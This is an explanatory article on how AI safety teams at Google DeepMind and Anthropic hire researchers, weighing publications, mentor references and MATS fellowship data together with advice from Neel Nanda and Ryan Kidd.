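In early 2025, Google DeepMind recruited for both teams through one advert, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*. It asked for extensive research experience, such as a PhD in machine learning, and listed publications at leading conferences as an advantage for either team.

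The shared advert listed publications as an advantage. In its Alignment Forum post from about the same time, the AGI safety team encouraged people without PhDs to apply but didn't say that papers would help. The fact that the 2026 post doesn't mention papers is therefore only weak evidence that the team has stopped caring about them.

Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) is the best evidence of a difference between teams in 2026, because it has the same job title as the Gemini Safety listing. Frontier Safety was one of the two main parts of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team in 2025. The job is to detect and prevent harm from misaligned AI agents. The listing requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and doesn't mention publications, but it does require experience with the risks of frontier models and experience working where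 people develop frontier AI. An engineer from another lab might therefore qualify without any papers, even if a new graduate with three NeurIPS papers doesn't.

For the engineering vacancy on its AGI safety team, Google asked for three years of software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, plus experience of working with research teams. It didn't ask for publications, but companies often don't when hiring engineers, so this vacancy is less useful for the comparison.

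Judging by the adverts, Gemini Safety seems to give papers somewhat more weight than the AGI safety team does. But there are only a handful of adverts, including copies that job boards may have left up after the vacancy closed, so the difference could also reflect who wrote each one.

### From adverts to hiring decisions

A stated requirement shows what an applicant may need to get past the first screen, but not what decides who gets an offer. Suppose 300 people apply for the senior Gemini Safety job and 60 of them have the required publication. The requirement removes the other 240, and the interviewers have to choose among the 60 on other grounds. They might compare the quality of the papers, or they might care much more about who has trained large models.

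Even when papers are optional, a screener with hundreds of qualified applicants may use them to shorten the list. Companies also write adverts partly to attract applicants, so the stated criteria may be more lenient than the ones screeners apply when they have too many good candidates. Anthropic, for example, encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, and explains that some good candidates wrongly rule themselves out.

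Neither lab publishes pass rates at each stage for similar applicants with and without publications, which one would need to measure how much publications matter. The stages suggest that a paper or post helps most in getting a first interview, and matters less as interviewers see for themselves how the applicant thinks and programs. It could matter again when an interviewer asks about the applicant's own research, but a paper's acceptance by referees helps little if the applicant can't explain why they ran an experiment.

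## MATS mentors, fellowships and references

Anthropic's fellowship is one of several in AI safety. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which a nonprofit runs in Berkeley and London, is among the largest. In the round that starts on 19 January 2027, fellows will spend 12 weeks working with researchers from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS pays them $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. According to MATS, more than 630 researchers had taken part by August 2026.

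A successful fellow leaves with a paper or post about the project and a mentor who watched them work on it. An employer can get the mentor's opinion much sooner than a conference's decision. A fellow who finishes on 10 April and submits a paper to the next NeurIPS would probably wait until September for a decision, but the mentor can talk to an employer in April. Fellows who do well can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives the mentor more time to judge their work. About 80% of recent applicants received the extension, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

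### Getting in

Ryan Kidd, who took part in the MATS pilot and then led the program's expansion, put its acceptance rate at 4% or 5% in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The next round, in summer 2026, was about as selective, with about 120 offers for some 2,200 applicants (MATS, 2026). A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed. For experimental research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. Only the top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. Neel Nanda runs a separate process, in which applicants spend about ten hours on a small research problem and present what they find.

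References were already associated with success when mentors ranked applicants. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants, who could each name up to two references. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who named someone at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. The references may not have caused this difference, because somebody who knows a safety researcher well enough to name them has often done safety research already. Applicants whom MATS rejected early also often hadn't yet named anyone, which lowers the figure for the rest.

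In an earlier round, MATS checked whether references from safety organisations predicted how well fellows did. Mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows with such a reference, and 7.31 to the other 54. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that these references added nothing to the prediction after accounting for the application reviewers' scores. This is weak evidence against references, because the sample is small and includes only people MATS had admitted. The analysts also recorded where each referee worked, but not what they said about the applicant.

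Past publications predicted future publications better than they predicted mentors' ratings. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, in the two rounds where reviewers scored applicants' publication records, those scores were the strongest single predictor of whether a fellow later published. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything MATS had measured about applicants in those rounds, including publication record, explained only 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Reviewers gave one score for the whole publication record, so the data can't show whether a forum post helps as much as a conference paper.

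### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical safety work. MATS calls his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't say how many of the 23 held each view. Teichman concluded that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They learned far more from either than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

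Teichman calls a trusted source of this kind a "calibrated reference", meaning someone whose standards the employer knows and can use to compare candidates. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant", and such praise doesn't help an employer choose between those students. But a mentor might have supervised 50 people and called only five of them ready to work alone. If the employer has hired two of those five and agreed, it has good reason to trust the same praise for a sixth.

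Teichman attributes this to a shortage of supervisors. Plenty of capable juniors want to enter the field, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. Employers therefore want people who need little help, and they are wary of using up a supervisor's time on a bad hire. Kidd describes the same pressure in the labs, where he believes one manager on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18 direct reports. Someone who supervised a paper knows how much help its author needed, which the paper itself doesn't show.

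The explanation is plausible, but MATS has an interest in it, because a reference from a well-known mentor is one of the main things its fellowship offers. The interviewees came from nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government as well as labs, so the finding may describe Anthropic or Google DeepMind less well than it describes a ten-person nonprofit. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented it.

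Employers also thought a normal three-month fellowship was often too short to show which fellows can work independently and which do well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Teichman proposed that mentors fill in a structured evaluation of each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence, which would make references easier to compare.

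MATS had asked similar questions in 31 interviews in early 2024. Lab safety teams then most wanted experienced "iterators", people who run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. The teams had more experiments waiting than staff to run them. They showed less interest in "connectors", who come up with new research directions. In 2025, employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimenting.

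A write-up of careful experiments, whether on LessWrong or at ICML, shows the skill that labs wanted in 2024 and still wanted in 2025. A conceptual forum post is better evidence of the skill that employers expect to need more of. That expectation is only a forecast, though, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

### Nanda as mentor and hiring manager

Nanda has seen hiring as a MATS mentor and as the head of a Google DeepMind team. He says hiring managers have to bet on people with little information, while every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore need evidence that is hard to fake. He thinks the best evidence of research skill is a record of taking projects from start to finish, and that papers are a great way to show it. If the record is good enough, interviews may only need to rule out serious problems and confirm that the person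 can write code and run experiments.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he called a paper "a portable credential". He doesn't mind whether someone wrote it during a prestigious PhD or alone, as long as employers have enough time to see that the work is good. A PhD from a famous lab makes employers more likely to spend that time. So he recommends that applicants tell people at the lab they want to join about their research, by email or at conferences, before or while they apply. He admits that the emails often get no answer, but thinks they are well worth sending.

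Nanda gave the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, an example of this from his own hiring. Josh Engels was doing a PhD in interpretability, and his research had already convinced Nanda that he was excellent. Nanda persuaded him to leave it a few years early and join the team. The case shows that a manager may seek out someone whose research they know, but not that forum posts alone are enough, since Engels was also a PhD student in the right subject.

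Nanda says poor engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. Many of them can write quick experiments for their own use, but at a large company they also have to work in code that hundreds of colleagues share and that nobody can hold in their head. That skill is hard to learn anywhere else. An exceptional researcher can get away with less of it, but for most people, publishing another paper is an inefficient way to improve their engineering.

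Nanda has a low opinion of most references. He says the custom, especially in the United States, is "to basically lie", and that how much people lie varies by place. A manager can use a reference only if they understand the culture it comes from or, ideally, know and trust the person giving it. He considers trusted references a major benefit of programmes like MATS, whose mentors often know the people who are hiring. Such references are especially useful for judging productivity and conscientiousness, which are very hard to assess in an interview.

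Nanda gives published work more weight than Teichman does. This matters most for someone who has written two excellent papers but has never worked with anyone the employer knows. Those papers are the best available evidence of research skill on Nanda's account, but on Teichman's the employer may still hesitate, because neither paper shows whether the author could manage without close supervision. Both would favour a fellow with a good paper and a mentor who says the fellow did most of the thinking.

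### Where mentors differ

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that job seekers need a strong piece of work with their name on it, sufficient technical skill, and references from people employers trust. He mentions conferences and arXiv as places to publish the work, but doesn't insist on either. He warns that a MATS fellowship often isn't enough for someone who leaves without a good piece of work.

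Admission to MATS depends on the mentor. Kidd thinks that not knowing about deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals, could badly hurt an application to Ethan Perez at Anthropic or to Buck Shlegeris, who works on control. He expects it to matter less for most interpretability projects. These are Kidd's impressions of his colleagues, but MATS's analysis of selection data also suggests that mentors want different things. Interpretability mentors favoured applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors favoured software engineering and soft skills. A forum post about deceptive alignment might therefore impress Shlegeris more than it would an interpretability mentor.

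Kidd and Nanda also give different advice about doctorates. Kidd says that applicants with research experience do much better at MATS on average, and that many people should stay in academia and get a PhD. Nanda, who doesn't have a PhD, thinks one is right for some people but often a bad idea, because they could spend those four to six years gaining experience at a lab. He cares more about whether they have a good mentor. About 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD, and 20% haven't finished a first degree.

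According to MATS, mentors in the winter 2023–24 round judged that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference within a year, but that only 41% could get a job offer from a safety team. So the mentors thought at least 36% could produce a top conference paper and still not get an offer. Fellows named publication record as one of the biggest obstacles they still faced, so papers may well have helped them, but their mentors evidently didn't think that being able to write one was enough.

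### What happened to the people they mentored

By July 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years, and seven of them worked at frontier AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours. That share, about 14%, isn't a success rate for job applications, because some of the rest had gone into government or regulation and others may never have applied to a lab.

Around ten members of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team did substantial mentoring outside the company in the year to February 2025. They supervised about 50 people, who produced about 25 papers, according to Google DeepMind. Nanda belongs to this team, so some people may be counted in both sets of figures. Google DeepMind didn't report how many of the 50 it later hired.

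MATS most recently reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It had put the share at about 80% in its call for summer 2026 applicants, and 78% of the 72 alumni who answered a 2024 survey said they were working on alignment. The apparent fall may not be real, because MATS didn't define the group the same way each time and fewer than half the alumni answered the 2024 survey. All three figures include alumni at nonprofits and other employers, so the share on lab safety teams must be lower.

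MATS also asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their resume, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The last figure is lower than one might expect from what Teichman's interviewees said about references. It may understate their importance, because alumni don't always know why an employer chose them and might count a mentor's quiet recommendation to a colleague as a connection.

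These figures can't separate the effects of selection, mentoring, papers and references, because successful fellows usually have all four. Like Anthropic, MATS picks people who already look promising, some because they have published. A mentor then suggests a good problem and catches mistakes, which improves the paper. The same mentor writes the reference, largely about the same project, and may work for the company that is hiring. Some fellows would have done well anyway. Kidd says the programme's main job with people like MATS alumnus Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is to get out of their way.

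A better test would compare the careers of the lowest-ranked MATS fellows with those of applicants on the waiting list who narrowly missed a place. About 63 applicants were on that list in summer 2026. This comparison could estimate how much the whole programme helps. To isolate the effect of references, MATS would also need to compare fellows with similar papers whose mentors were known to different employers.

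### Applicants without a mentor

When employers rely on trusted references, people who don't know anyone in the field are at a disadvantage. Fellowships only partly solve this, since MATS turns away about 95% of applicants. But applicants don't need a well-connected reference to get in. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked for summer 2026, 140 hadn't named a reference at a safety organisation.

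Conference papers also depend partly on connections. Nanda advises writing them with someone who knows the academic conventions, and ICLR's low acceptance rate for outsiders suggests that working without such help is a real handicap. A forum post or preprint is easier to finish alone, but the author still has to get someone to read it.

Nanda advises writing to junior researchers, particularly papers' first authors, instead of famous team leaders, and starting with a specific question instead of a request for mentoring. A good exchange can grow into a longer collaboration. An applicant's own post or preprint is useful here even if no hiring manager ever opens it, because it gives a possible mentor a reason to reply. One reply isn't a calibrated reference, however, because someone who has read a single post can vouch for its argument but not for how its author works over several months.

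Kidd recommends applying to several fellowships, since experience in one can help applicants get into another. In 2026, MATS launched a residency that supports people for 6 to 24 months. MATS says it judges the quality of applicants' work and doesn't require a PhD, an extensive publication record or a background in AI safety. The next application window opens in March 2027.
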